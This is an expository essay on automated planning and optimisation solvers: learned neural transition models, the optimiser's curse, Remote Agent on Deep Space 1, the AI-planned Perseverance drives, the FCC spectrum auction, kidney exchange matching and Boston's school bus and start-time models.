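An LLM that plans for itself can read the names in the description, whereas a SAT solver receives only numbers. The LLM could, in principle, detect that a description of a building has doors but no locks. The experiment by Corrêa and colleagues did not reward this, because VAL checked plans against the PDDL files and would have rejected a plan containing a sensible action, such as unlocking a door, that the domain file did not define.

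### Neural networks as constraints

An LLM writes a description from text, but a process that nobody can describe well in words, such as how a particular truck burns fuel, may be easier to learn from records. Each record gives a state, an action and the state that followed, and a neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models* (Say, Sanner and colleagues, 2019) presents HD-MILP-Plan, a planner that converts the trained network into constraints for a MILP solver.

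The conversion works because these networks consist of simple units called ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs y, which equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum is already linear. For the rest, the solver needs a yes-or-no variable z and a constant M larger than any value x can take, positive or negative:

y ≥ x,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ x + M(1 − z),  y ≤ Mz

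These inequalities force y to equal x when z is 1 and to equal 0 when z is 0. The solver can set z to 1 only when x is at least 0, and to 0 only when x is at most 0, so y always equals the larger of x and 0.

Each step of the plan has its own copy of the network, and the state each copy predicts is the input to the next. A network with 100 ReLUs therefore needs 1,000 yes-or-no variables for a ten-step plan. *Reward Potentials for Planning with Learned Neural Network Transition Models* (2019) explains that training varies the weights while the data stay fixed, whereas planning fixes the weights and the solver varies the actions and states to get the highest total reward.

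This version handles only continuous quantities. For discrete states, *Compact and Efficient Encodings for Planning in Factored State and Action Spaces* (2018) uses *binarized* networks, whose weights and outputs take only two values. The output of each unit then depends on whether enough of its inputs match its weights. This rule can be written as clauses for a SAT solver.

In both cases, the solver treats the network's predictions as facts, so a proof of optimality holds only for those predictions.

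### How an optimiser finds the errors

Suppose a truck's fuel use for a trip depends on its speed. The records cover speeds from 30 to 60 kilometres per hour, and within that range faster trips used less fuel, falling from 9 units to 6. A ReLU network is made of straight pieces, so beyond the data it may simply continue the same line:

| Speed (km/h) | Predicted fuel | Actual fuel |
|---|---|---|
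| 30 | 9 | 9 |
| 60 | 6 | 6 |
| 110 | 1 | 11 |

The network fits all its data exactly. If the solver may choose any speed up to 110, it chooses 110, because the network predicts the lowest fuel use at that speed. The truck has 10 units in its tank and runs out before it arrives. A cruder planner that only compared speeds from past trips would have chosen 60 and delivered the package.

The solver looks for the lowest predicted fuel use, and a prediction can be low because the speed is economical or because the network is wrong. Overestimates do little damage here. If the network had predicted 20 units at 110, the solver would have avoided that speed.

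The same thing happens even when errors are random and equally likely in both directions. Suppose a solver compares several equally good plans, and the network's predictions of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest prediction will usually be one whose value the network overestimated. On average, the overestimate is 1.5 with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

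There are three common remedies, and the truck shows how each can work or fail:

- **Staying near the data.** If a constraint limits the speed to the range in the records, the solver chooses 60 and the truck arrives. The cost is that the solver can never discover a better speed outside that range.
- **Penalising uncertainty.** Several networks trained on the same records may agree at 60 but predict 1, 4 and 10 units at 110. The average at 110 is 5, which still looks better than 6. If the objective adds the gap between the highest and lowest predictions, the score at 110 becomes 14, and 60 wins. This fails if all the networks continue the same line, because they then agree on the wrong answer.
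- **Replanning.** HD-MILP-Plan observes the state after each step and plans the remaining steps again. At 110, the truck uses 1.1 units for each tenth of the trip instead of the predicted 0.1. The planner sees the lower fuel level every time, but the network still predicts that 110 is the most economical speed. After nine tenths of the trip, 0.1 units remain, which is exactly what the network predicts the truck will need, so the planner keeps going and the truck runs out.

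Replanning handles disturbances well, such as a delay at a junction, because the next plan starts from the true state. To correct a faulty network, the planner also has to learn from what it observes. If the truck slowed to 60 after the first tenth, it would arrive with 3.5 units left.

The truck example is invented, so it shows how these remedies work but not how often they succeed. Their success rate depends on how much of the relevant range the records cover and on whether the networks' predictions differ where they are wrong.

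### When a stronger solver does more harm

Given a faulty description of the world, a stronger solver can do more harm than a weaker one only if it returns a different plan, rather than finding the same optimum faster. When the plans differ, the outcome depends mainly on the kind of error in the description.

Better search usually does no harm when the errors are small and random. Suppose the plans' true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. When the number of plans rises from 10 to 1,000, the average true value of the chosen plan rises from 1.1 to 2.3, and its average predicted value from 2.2 to 4.6. The user gets a better plan, although it falls further short of its predicted value.

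Better search becomes harmful when the errors grow towards the extremes and make extreme options look good, as they did for the truck's speed. The further the solver then moves from familiar plans, the worse the real result. Hard limits make this more serious. Using slightly more fuel than predicted matters little if the solver planned to arrive with the tank half full, but it strands the truck if the solver planned to arrive with the tank empty. Optimal plans often reach such limits, because unused capacity usually has no value in the objective.

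The clearest case is a model that maximises a quantity the user wanted to minimise. *OptArgus* (2026), a study of errors in LLM-written optimisation models, includes examples. An exact solver then returns the worst plan that the constraints allow, while a weak solver that stops early may return a mediocre one.

A solver without an objective can also do more harm as it gets stronger. Suppose a delivery is actually impossible, but the description omits a precondition and so allows one complicated plan. A strong solver finds this false plan, whereas a weak one runs out of time and the dispatcher looks for another way to make the delivery. But if there are many valid plans, the extra strength makes little difference, because both solvers will probably find one that doesn't depend on the error.

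Exact solving also makes some errors easier to detect. When Li and Hai raise a budget and the lowest cost goes up, they can conclude that the model is wrong, because the solver found the true minimum both times. A weaker solver might have missed the better plan in the second search. Their full set of tests takes about 25 solver calls per model, each lasting a few milliseconds.

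## Spacecraft that carried out computed plans

In May 1999, the NASA spacecraft Deep Space 1 carried out plans that a program had computed on board. The program, Remote Agent, commanded parts of the spacecraft for most of a day and, three days later, for several more hours. Its developers at NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) published detailed accounts of the flight, including the failures. Readers can use these accounts to examine whether each problem came from the plan, the description or the executor.

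### From two goals to a schedule

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes three programs that worked together. The planner turned goals into a schedule of activities. The executive broke each activity down into commands and sent them to the ordinary flight software. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared the commands with sensor readings, inferred the state of the hardware and suggested repairs.

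The planner started from only two goals: to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's position and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. According to its domain description, finding the position required pictures of certain asteroids. The planner got a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software, scheduled the pictures and added a turn wherever the camera would otherwise point the wrong way.

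The description consisted of rules about timelines. Each timeline covered one aspect of the spacecraft, such as the state of the engine or the direction in which the spacecraft pointed. Under one rule, a period of thrusting uses 2,416 watts, must come directly between two periods of engine standby, and must fall within a period when the spacecraft holds a fixed direction. The planner kept adding activities until the schedule satisfied every rule. Jónsson, Morris and colleagues report in *Planning in Interplanetary Space* (2000) that the model had 18 timelines and 42 types of activity or state, and that one plan had 154 entries and 232 constraints.

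The developers modelled only the equipment that the experiment needed. They also allowed only turns that kept the solar panels facing the Sun.

### Why the planner was not a SAT planner

Remote Agent's planner was a specialised program that did not produce a formula for a SAT solver. It extended a partial plan one decision at a time, worked out the consequences for the other constraints, and backtracked when it reached a dead end.

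Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) explain in *The New Millennium Remote Agent* why classical planning did not fit Deep Space 1. STRIPS actions are instantaneous, but the spacecraft's engine had to thrust for long periods with interruptions, and the planner had to track the total. The length of a turn depended on where it started and ended, and overlapping activities had to share limited electrical power. A SAT encoding with one step per second would need 172,800 copies of every variable for a two-day plan. Encodings that treat times as numbers avoid this, but LPSAT, which combined a SAT solver with linear arithmetic, appeared only in the year of the flight.

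Computing resources were also limited. Remote Agent had 32 megabytes of memory and could use at most 45% of a processor that ran at about 20 megahertz. Even the specialised planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan.

To achieve that speed, the team wrote rules that set which choices the planner tried first and sometimes which it ignored. Jónsson and colleagues had proved that their basic method can find a plan whenever one exists, but they acknowledge that this guarantee was lost once the rules could exclude choices. Their theorem therefore did not cover the planner that flew.

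Livingstone was closer to a SAT solver, because it reduced many kinds of question to a search in propositional logic. To diagnose a fault, it searched for the most likely combination of component states consistent with the commands and the sensor readings. To repair one, it used the same model and search algorithm to find the most efficient commands that would restore the functions the executive required. The executive used the diagnoses to update its record of the hardware, like the clerk in the truck example, and issued the repairs as commands, like the dispatcher.

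Livingstone's model also made some allowance for failures that nobody had foreseen. Components could be in an "unknown" state, which was compatible with any behaviour. If a valve behaved in a way that no other state could explain, Livingstone could still diagnose a failure.

### A plan for one executor and not another

Plan validators use a definition of a valid plan that does not depend on the executive, the system that will carry out the plan. Jónsson and colleagues consider this unrealistic. In their definition, each executive has a function that labels a candidate plan as executable, not executable or undetermined. A candidate counts as a plan for that executive only if the function labels it "executable".

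On Deep Space 1, the planner had to settle everything except the exact times, which it could leave as ranges. If a turn took ten minutes longer than expected, the executive could start the engine later, as long as the remaining constraints allowed it. A simpler executive that could only follow a fixed timetable could not use this flexible schedule as a plan. It would need exact times, and one slow turn could make the rest of its plan useless.

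Even when the translation is correct and the description of the world is accurate, a plan can fail because the executor cannot make the adjustments the plan leaves open.

### Testing the description before the flight

The team ran 269 tests of the planner for each of six software releases and more than 300 tests of Remote Agent on simple simulators. They could run only 12 different tests on the two most realistic testbeds, because the testbeds could not run faster than real time and other Deep Space 1 engineers also needed them.

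Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that some of the tests assumed the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, when real turns could take more than an hour. The team had also shortened the planned experiment from six days to two, which removed most of the slack between activities. With longer turns and less slack, the planner sometimes ran out of time before it found a plan. The team discovered the problem a few months before the flight and redesigned the experiment to avoid the worst cases. They estimated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times, and prepared a procedure in case it did.

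By then the developers were reluctant to change the description, because every change required another round of tests. In March 1999, the managers of Deep Space 1 worried about how switching off the camera would affect its temperature, so they decided that Remote Agent should not do it. The team had already planned to simulate a camera switch stuck on, to test how the software handled faults. They kept this simulated fault active throughout the experiment, so Remote Agent could never switch the camera off.

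The false information about the switch made the plans more suitable for the real spacecraft, but only because people outside the software knew about the temperature risk and could predict how the planner would respond to a stuck switch.

### Three surprises in flight

The experiment began on the morning of Monday, 17 May. The planner soon backtracked much more than it had in a ground test the day before, although the conditions were supposed to be the same. The team later found that the file of asteroids on the spacecraft differed from the one on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It still produced a correct plan. Bernard and colleagues admit that their unease at the time resembled the objections of people who distrusted autonomous spacecraft.

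Execution then went well for many hours. When the simulated fault prevented the camera from switching off, the executive tried the repairs that Livingstone suggested. When those failed, it abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state and requested a new plan, in which the camera stayed on.

At about seven on Tuesday morning, controllers realised that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine when it should have. The plan included the shutdown, but two processes in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, so neither could continue. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The team collected information about the problem and then stopped the experiment, with about 70% of its objectives complete.

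The fault was a gap in the executive's code that could cause a deadlock only if events happened in an unlikely order, and it had not done so in thousands of opportunities on the ground. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they had found the same kind of error two years earlier in another part of the executive. They used a model checker, a program that examines every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software. In the 1997 case, a process checked for new events and began to wait if it found none. If an event occurred just after the check, the process missed it and kept waiting.

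The simplified version took about 12 person-weeks to write and covered only part of the executive. After the flight, the researchers took up the new failure as a challenge, without contact with the engineers who were debugging it. They picked out a suspicious piece of code by eye, modelled it and found the error that had occurred in space.

The Remote Agent team wrote a correction within hours, but the managers of Deep Space 1 decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. They accepted a new six-hour experiment, which the team had designed and tested overnight. It ran on Friday with the old code and completed the remaining objectives.

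During this second run, a message about the engine's state was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so Livingstone's estimate of that state was wrong. The error turned out to be harmless. The developers knew that lost messages could cause such errors. Resending the readings at regular intervals would have prevented them, but the team had considered that unnecessary for a short experiment.

The first of these problems came from a difference between two input files, which affected what the ground team expected more than what the spacecraft did. In the second, the plan was right but the executor failed to carry it out. The third was a failure of world fidelity in which the rules about the engine were correct and only the information about its current state was wrong. Jónsson and colleagues, who built the planner, say that it "performed flawlessly", and nothing in the other accounts contradicts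 them. Even a machine-checked proof that every plan obeyed the description would not have prevented the deadlock or the lost message.

### Plans that people edited first

Nobody on the ground approved Remote Agent's plans before the executive began to carry them out. For NASA's two rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004, however, staff on Earth prepared the next day's activities each day with the help of a program called MAPGEN (Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator). "Mixed-initiative" means that both the program and its user can propose changes.

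Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues describe MAPGEN as combining a constraint-based planner with an existing plan editor that also modelled the rovers' resources. According to SpaceNews, MAPGEN built a possible plan from the activities that scientists wanted, and a human planner could then revise it many times. MAPGEN enforced the rules and constraints throughout. In *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues present it as a tool to assist the operations staff, who remained responsible for the daily plan.

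The scientists usually wanted more than a rover could do in a day, so someone had to decide what to leave out. Suppose the program drops a photograph of a rock to save power, but a geologist knows that the rover will leave the area tomorrow. The geologist can restore the photograph and remove something less urgent, even if the program's description of the problem doesn't include tomorrow's drive. The program can then check that the new plan fits the power limit.

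In this arrangement, the person's knowledge makes up for gaps in the description, and the program's constraints catch the person's mistakes. It protects less well against a wrong figure that the person and the program both rely on, such as one that understates the camera's power use.

### The Mars drives of December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover followed routes that a generative AI model had planned. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls them the first drives on another world planned by AI. For 28 years, human drivers had planned Mars rovers' routes by studying the terrain and setting waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. At each waypoint, the rover starts a new set of instructions.

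For these drives, engineers at JPL gave the task to Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Claude analysed orbital images and data on the slope of the ground, identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. In *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Anthropic adds that the engineers first supplied information from years of driving the rover. Claude then built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

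Claude planned the route without a planner or solver searching a PDDL file. Its information about the terrain came from the images, the slope data and the engineers' material, so its plan could miss anything they did not show. This happened at a narrow corridor between sand ripples, where ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen gave the human drivers a clearer view of the ripples. The drivers therefore divided that part of the route more finely. According to Anthropic, the plans needed only minor changes like this one.

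The engineers also ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says they did this to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and any hazards on the way. The drivers' pictures could show hazards that a simulation based only on the orbital images would miss.

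Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. Between waypoints, its own navigation system, AutoNav, chose the route past obstacles. According to ScienceAlert, AutoNav processes images and plans while the rover is moving. JPL's reconstruction of the second drive shows a height map made from the rover's data, with several possible paths branching out ahead of the rover.

AutoNav uses close views of the ground but cannot plan far ahead. Combined with a route planned from orbit, it lets the rover avoid a distant boulder field and still steer around a nearby rock that the orbital images did not show. But revising the path from new images helps only with hazards the cameras can detect, and sand that looks firm may give way under a wheel. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

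The two drives show that a general-purpose AI model can produce a usable route on Mars, at least when experts prepare its information and check the result. Two drives are too few to show how often it would make a serious mistake. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that the method will halve route-planning time, but neither account compares Claude's routes with routes human drivers planned over the same ground.

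### Who wrote, tested and could stop the plans

The three missions divided the work between people and software in different ways:

| | Remote Agent | MAPGEN | Perseverance drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provided the description | The developers of its three programs, with spacecraft engineers | NASA developers, with daily requests from scientists | JPL engineers selected the information, and Claude interpreted the terrain |
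| How people tested it or its plans | Hundreds of simulated runs before the flight | The program enforced rules while a person revised each plan | Drivers reviewed the routes, and engineers simulated the commands |
| Who could stop a plan | Ground controllers or the spacecraft's fault protection, during execution | Operations staff, before sending it | JPL engineers, before sending it |

The developers of Remote Agent had trouble dividing up the work of writing the description. Specialists in the planner, the executive and Livingstone each wrote a model of every part of the spacecraft, so anyone who wanted to understand how Remote Agent would operate the camera had to talk to three people. Some difficulties arose because parts of a model rested on conflicting assumptions that nobody had written down. Bernard and colleagues recommend that future teams each take one part of the spacecraft,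 such as its attitude control, and that the experts on that part write the models themselves.

Testing also has to cover more when software makes the plan on board. MAPGEN's users could examine the next day's plan, and JPL's engineers could simulate a particular drive. But before the 1999 flight, nobody could know exactly which plans Remote Agent would produce, because faults might occur at any time. The team therefore had to test a sample of situations and judge whether the planner would also work in the others.

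The spacecraft also differed in when a plan could be stopped. Engineers could reject a rover's plan before sending it, but a signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so they could not supervise the drive as it happened. On Deep Space 1, controllers could shut down Remote Agent with a single command, but they could not communicate with the spacecraft while it was photographing asteroids. During those periods, the experiment relied on the spacecraft's own fault protection, which could also shut Remote Agent down. This protection did not depend on Remote Agent's planner or executive, so it could still work if they failed.

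In all these cases, expert teams had unusually good models of their machines. Remote Agent cost about $8 million over four years, and its developers filed 580 problem reports in the last two. The hardware faults it handled in flight were simulated, so the experiment provides little evidence about how it would have handled real ones. Most of the published accounts come from the organisations that built or used the software.

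Engineers can list a spacecraft's switches, measure the power each instrument uses and test commands on a duplicate computer, but a dispatcher has no duplicate of the roads, drivers and customers that a delivery depends on.

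## Solvers whose answers institutions carry out

In each of the three cases below, the solver could only return an answer. An institution then acted on it by paying broadcasters, arranging operations or trying to change when schools open. Researchers and journalists documented all three unusually well, partly because the projects were large or controversial. The cases show how a solver's answer can have effects, but not how often such answers turn out badly.

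### Fitting television stations into fewer channels

From March 2016 to April 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held an auction to transfer radio spectrum from television to wireless internet. Wireless companies need large unbroken blocks of spectrum, so a single television station that refused to sell could have broken up a block or demanded an enormous price. Congress had removed this obstacle in 2012 by letting the FCC move stations to other channels, as long as their coverage stayed free of harmful interference. The FCC could buy out some stations and pack the rest into fewer channels.

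*Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) describes SATFC, the program that checked whether a given set of stations would fit into the available channels. It writes a formula with a true-or-false variable for each station and channel, which is true if the station broadcasts on that channel. Some clauses give every station at least one channel. Most of the others forbid combinations that would cause interference, such as two neighbouring stations on the same channel. With channels up to 36 available, the formula for all the stations had 73,187 variables and 2,917,866 clauses.

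The FCC supplied the interference data. It used a physical simulation, based on each antenna's location and power, to find about 2.6 million interfering combinations among 2,990 stations in the US and Canada.

The formula has no objective function and no actions. The auction's rules determined what followed from each answer. The FCC first offered each station a high price for its broadcast rights. A station that declined an offer left the auction and kept the right to a channel. For each station still bidding, SATFC checked whether it could have a channel alongside all the stations that had left. If it could, the FCC did not need to buy the station and lowered the offer. If it could not, the offer stopped falling and became the price for buying the station.

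Suppose stations A, B and C all interfere with one another, and only two channels remain. A is not for sale. B will sell for at least $30 million, and C for at least $10 million. Both offers start at $50 million and fall by $1 million at a time, with B's falling first in each round. Either B or C would fit alongside A, so both offers fall until B declines $29 million and keeps a channel. C no longer fits, so the FCC buys C for $30 million.

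Now suppose SATFC runs out of time when it first checks B. The rules treat this as a "no", so B's offer stays at $50 million. C's offer keeps falling until C declines $9 million and takes the second channel. The FCC pays $20 million more than before, and a station worth $30 million to its owner gives up its channel instead of one worth $10 million. As *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) explains, a time-out on a solvable problem means the auction either acquires a station unnecessarily or pays too much for one.

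This rule made the solver's failures expensive but safe. A mistaken "yes" would have been worse, because the FCC would have promised a channel that did not exist. But every "yes" comes with a satisfying assignment, which a simple program can check against the interference data.

### What a faster solver was worth

An auction could involve tens of thousands of these checks. They had to run one after another, because each depended on which stations had already left, and the FCC's timetable allowed only minutes for each. Most checks were easy, since the new station often fitted without moving any other. On a sample of the harder ones, two leading MILP solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, each solved fewer than half within a minute. The best existing SAT solver solved 80%, and SATFC solved 96%.

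Newman and colleagues built SATFC from two existing SAT solvers and added techniques that exploit the structure of the auction. For example, if a set of stations fits, every subset of it also fits, so SATFC could reuse old answers for new questions. An automatic search over the design's 191 adjustable parameters produced eight versions with different strengths, which ran in parallel.

The team then simulated 20 national auctions with three different checkers. The "greedy" checker only looks for a free channel for the new station and never moves the others. PicoSAT is an ordinary SAT solver. The table gives average costs relative to SATFC:

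| Checker | Checks solved | Payments to stations | Broadcasting value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATFC | 99.90% | 1 | 1 |
| PicoSAT | 99.77% | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| Greedy | 98.03% | 3.55 | 2.85 |

PicoSAT solved almost as many checks as SATFC, but simulated payments rose by half when it was used. A few unsolved checks can raise payments this much because each one stops an offer that might otherwise have fallen much further.

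The dollar amounts are less informative. The simulated auctions cost $5.1 billion more on average with the greedy checker than with SATFC, which implies that they cost about $2 billion with SATFC. The FCC paid $10.05 billion in the real auction, so the model of what stations would accept was not accurate enough to show how much SATFC saved. SATFC's developers ran this comparison themselves, with support from the FCC, but they published the simulator so that others could repeat it.

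### From a verdict to a payment

SATFC affected the auction because the FCC had committed in advance to rules that turned each of the solver's verdicts into a lower offer or a final price. The solver had no access to the FCC's money or to any transmitter. Broadcasters could decline an offer, but the rules did not let officials weigh each verdict before acting on it.

The FCC paid 175 stations and sold the freed spectrum for $19.8 billion. Few of those stations went off the air. According to StreamTV Insider's *Broadcasters score $10B from FCC's spectrum auctions*, 30 moved to a lower channel and 133 gave up their licences but planned to share another station's channel. Only 12 gave up their spectrum without indicating any plan to share, according to Next TV's *Spectrum Auction Leaves Most TV Stations in Business*. TVNewsCheck reported that 987 stations had to change channels, including the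 30 paid to do so.

The formula protected only stations to which Congress had guaranteed a channel. TV Technology's *987 Stations Displaced, 175 Broadcasters to Split $10 Billion* lists 3,778 licences for translators, which relay a station's signal to places it does not otherwise reach, and 1,965 for low-power stations. None had a guaranteed channel or a share of the $1.75 billion that Congress set aside for moving costs. Leaving them out was a policy choice. More clauses could have protected them, but would have left the FCC less room for everyone else. A viewer who depended on a translator could lose a channel even if SATFC answered every question correctly.

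### Kidney matches that fail before surgery

Someone who needs a kidney may have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. A kidney exchange looks for other pairs in the same position. In a *cycle* of two pairs, each donor gives a kidney to the other pair's patient. In a *chain*, a donor with no patient of their own gives a kidney to the first patient, whose donor gives to the next patient, and so on.

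An integer program can choose among these possibilities. Each possible cycle or chain has a variable that is 1 if the program selects it and 0 otherwise. The constraints prevent any donor or patient from being in two selected cycles or chains, and the objective is usually to maximise the number of transplants, sometimes with extra weight for particular patients. The data come from hospitals' records and tests of which donors and patients seem compatible. Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2013) report in *Results about, and Algorithms For, Robust Probabilistic Kidney Exchange Matching* that the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) in the US used an algorithm of theirs of this general kind.

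A kidney exchange solver produces a list of proposed matches for hospitals to carry out, but many matches fail before the transplant. *Position-Indexed Formulations for Kidney Exchange* (2016) explains that more thorough tests may reveal a problem, a patient or donor may become too ill, or the patient may receive a kidney from elsewhere. *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (2018) notes that in many exchanges, more than 50% of individual proposed transplants fail. INFORMS's *Even with the latest innovations in kidney exchange* reports, citing UNOS, that about 90% of planned matches fail.

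These figures may measure different things. If each transplant in a three-way cycle has a 50% chance of going ahead and the chances are independent, the whole cycle goes ahead 12.5% of the time. One failure stops the cycle, because a pair whose patient cannot receive a kidney has no reason to give one away.

### How failure changes the best match

Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2019), in *Failure-Aware Kidney Exchange*, propose maximising the number of transplants that the exchange can expect to happen, instead of the number it plans. Suppose a pair could join either a three-way cycle or a two-way cycle, but not both. The usual objective always selects the three-way cycle, since three is more than two. If each transplant independently goes ahead with probability p, the expected numbers are 3p³ for the three-way cycle and 2p² for the two-way cycle:

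| Chance for each transplant | Three-way cycle | Two-way cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.19 | 1.62 |
| 67% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The three-way cycle is better only if p is above two thirds. At the failure rates in the published accounts, the usual objective would select the worse match.

A failure disrupts a chain less than a cycle, because the transplants before the first failure can still happen. A chain of three has an expected value of p + p² + p³, which is 0.88 when p is 50%. That is more than twice the value of a three-way cycle, although both plan three transplants. Chains also make the integer program harder to write, because a transplant's value depends on its position in the chain.

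*Failure-Aware Kidney Exchange* reports significant gains in the expected number of lives saved, both in simulations and on real data from 2010 to 2014, and describes them as robust to uncertainty about the true failure rate. But *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* describes the method as very sensitive to the failure probabilities, which nobody knows precisely.

The example with two cycles suggests how both could be right. Suppose the program uses 70% for every transplant and the true figure is 60%. It wrongly selects the three-way cycle, but the loss is small, because that cycle is worth 0.65 transplants and the two-way cycle is worth 0.72. An error about particular patients can do more damage. Suppose the program uses 80% for the transplants in the three-way cycle and 70% for those in the two-way cycle. It again selects the three-way cycle. If the true figure for that cycle is only 40%,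 the expected number of transplants is 0.19 instead of 0.98. An uncertain overall rate may therefore matter less than errors that make some matches look better than they are.

Another remedy is to test a few possible transplants before choosing among them. *Improving Policy-Constrained Kidney Exchange via Pre-Screening* (2020) studies this approach while keeping the exchange's matching policy fixed. In experiments that included UNOS data, screening around ten transplants more than doubled the total weight of the final match. This could suit an exchange whose rules prevent it from changing its objective. However, the experiments assumed that donors, patients and hospitals would not respond strategically.

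Neither remedy makes the exchange fair by itself. Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm point out in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange* that maximising the total marginalises "highly sensitised" patients, whose immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys. Adding failure probabilities could make these patients even less likely to be matched if their final tests are more likely to fail. An exchange can give them extra weight, but someone has to decide how many other transplants to give up to help them.

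Recent practice also shows that deciding which matches are possible is partly a medical judgement. *Innovative strategies in kidney paired donation* describes one centre that carried out 135 paired-donation transplants in a year, which its staff believe is the most anywhere. The centre accepted some pairings across blood-group or tissue barriers, and included compatible pairs, who did not need an exchange. In 3 to 15 months of follow-up, one patient died and one transplanted kidney failed. These results cover only patients who had surgery, so we cannot compare them with failure rates for planned matches.

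### Boston's bus routes

Boston's school district used one answer from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and withdrew another. The district had 125 public schools and spent more than a tenth of its $1 billion budget on transport. Most schools started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that one bus could serve up to three schools in a morning. The MIT team won the district's competition to find better routes.

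*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) divides the routing problem into several integer programs. The variables determine which stop each student uses, which trips serve each school and which bus makes each trip. The constraints limit walking distances, riding times and the number of students on a bus, and ensure that students in wheelchairs get a suitable vehicle. The main objective is to use as few buses as possible. The district provided data about students and schools, and Google Maps provided travel times.

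The solver's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the routes staff had drawn by hand. The district chose to remove only 50 buses in the first year, which saved nearly $5 million without lengthening the average ride of about 23 minutes. The model treated travel times as fixed, so it left out accidents and unusual traffic. To compensate, the team required buses to arrive 10 or 15 minutes before school began, and accepted that some would still be late.

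### The timetable that Boston withdrew

Finding good start times is a different problem. Each school has a variable for every possible start time, and exactly one of these variables must be 1. The cost of a timetable depends on pairs of schools, because the district saves money when a bus can finish at one school and reach another in time. Bertsimas and colleagues combined this cost with the district's other aims in a weighted sum. A computer then repeatedly chose a few schools at random and found the best times for them, keeping the other schools' times fixed. This usually gives a good timetable but does not prove that it is the best.

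The district had asked parents and staff what they valued, and four aims emerged: later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, priority for schools with many special-needs students, and moving money saved on buses to classrooms. The district also wanted the result to be fair. The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district picked a timetable that did well on these measures. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The team estimated savings of up to $18 million.

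On 6 December 2017, the Boston School Committee unanimously approved the policy behind the plan. Families then saw the new schedule, which changed the times of 84% of schools. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that 17 schools would open at least two hours earlier. One elementary school would finish at 1:55 instead of 4:10, so working parents would have to arrange and pay for more care. The Henderson School, which teaches students with serious medical needs alongside others, would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. One of its families already needed almost two hours to get a three-year-old with a feeding tube ready for school.

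Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the changes, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). On 22 December, the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable. In a letter that the Dorchester Reporter printed in full, Chang defended the timetable's aims but acknowledged "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

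### What the refusal revealed

The district's four aims covered when schools should start and finish, but not how much families would have to change their routines. Its survey didn't measure this either, because parents and staff scored each possible start time separately. A parent could rate 7:30 and 9:30 equally and still be unable to switch from one to the other.

The model could have included a cost for change. Suppose moving an elementary school from 9:30 to 7:30 saves $100,000 a year on buses, and moving it to 8:30 saves $60,000. If nothing else matters, 7:30 is best. If the objective also subtracts $50,000 for each hour of change, the net benefit is zero at 7:30 and $10,000 at 8:30, so 8:30 is best. At $70,000 an hour, the school stays at 9:30. The technical appendix by Bertsimas and colleagues lists such a cost among the possibilities they explored with the district. The model could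 therefore express the value of keeping start times stable, and the difficulty was in recognising how much weight that value deserved.

Bertsimas and colleagues argue that families' concerns can be added to the same model as further objectives. They also hope that optimisation will let leaders follow "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" instead of yielding to special interests. But parents could agree with the broad aim of later high school starts and still object to the timetable when they saw how it would burden their own family.

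In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab says he opposed the plan at first, but after meeting the MIT team he concluded that it was better for most people. The team showed him a photograph of protesters, nearly all of them white, although white families made up only about 15% of the district. Families who were happy with their new times probably paid less attention. On this view, the refusal protected people who had done well under the old timetable.

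That cannot be the whole explanation, since civil rights groups opposed the plan too. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston branch of the NAACP and two other organisations objected to the district's measure of fairness. The district had shown that the changes were spread evenly across racial groups, but the organisations replied that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours, so the same change could hurt them more. It is easy to calculate how evenly timetable changes are spread from a list of students and schools, but measuring the burden on families also requires information about their jobs and childcare.

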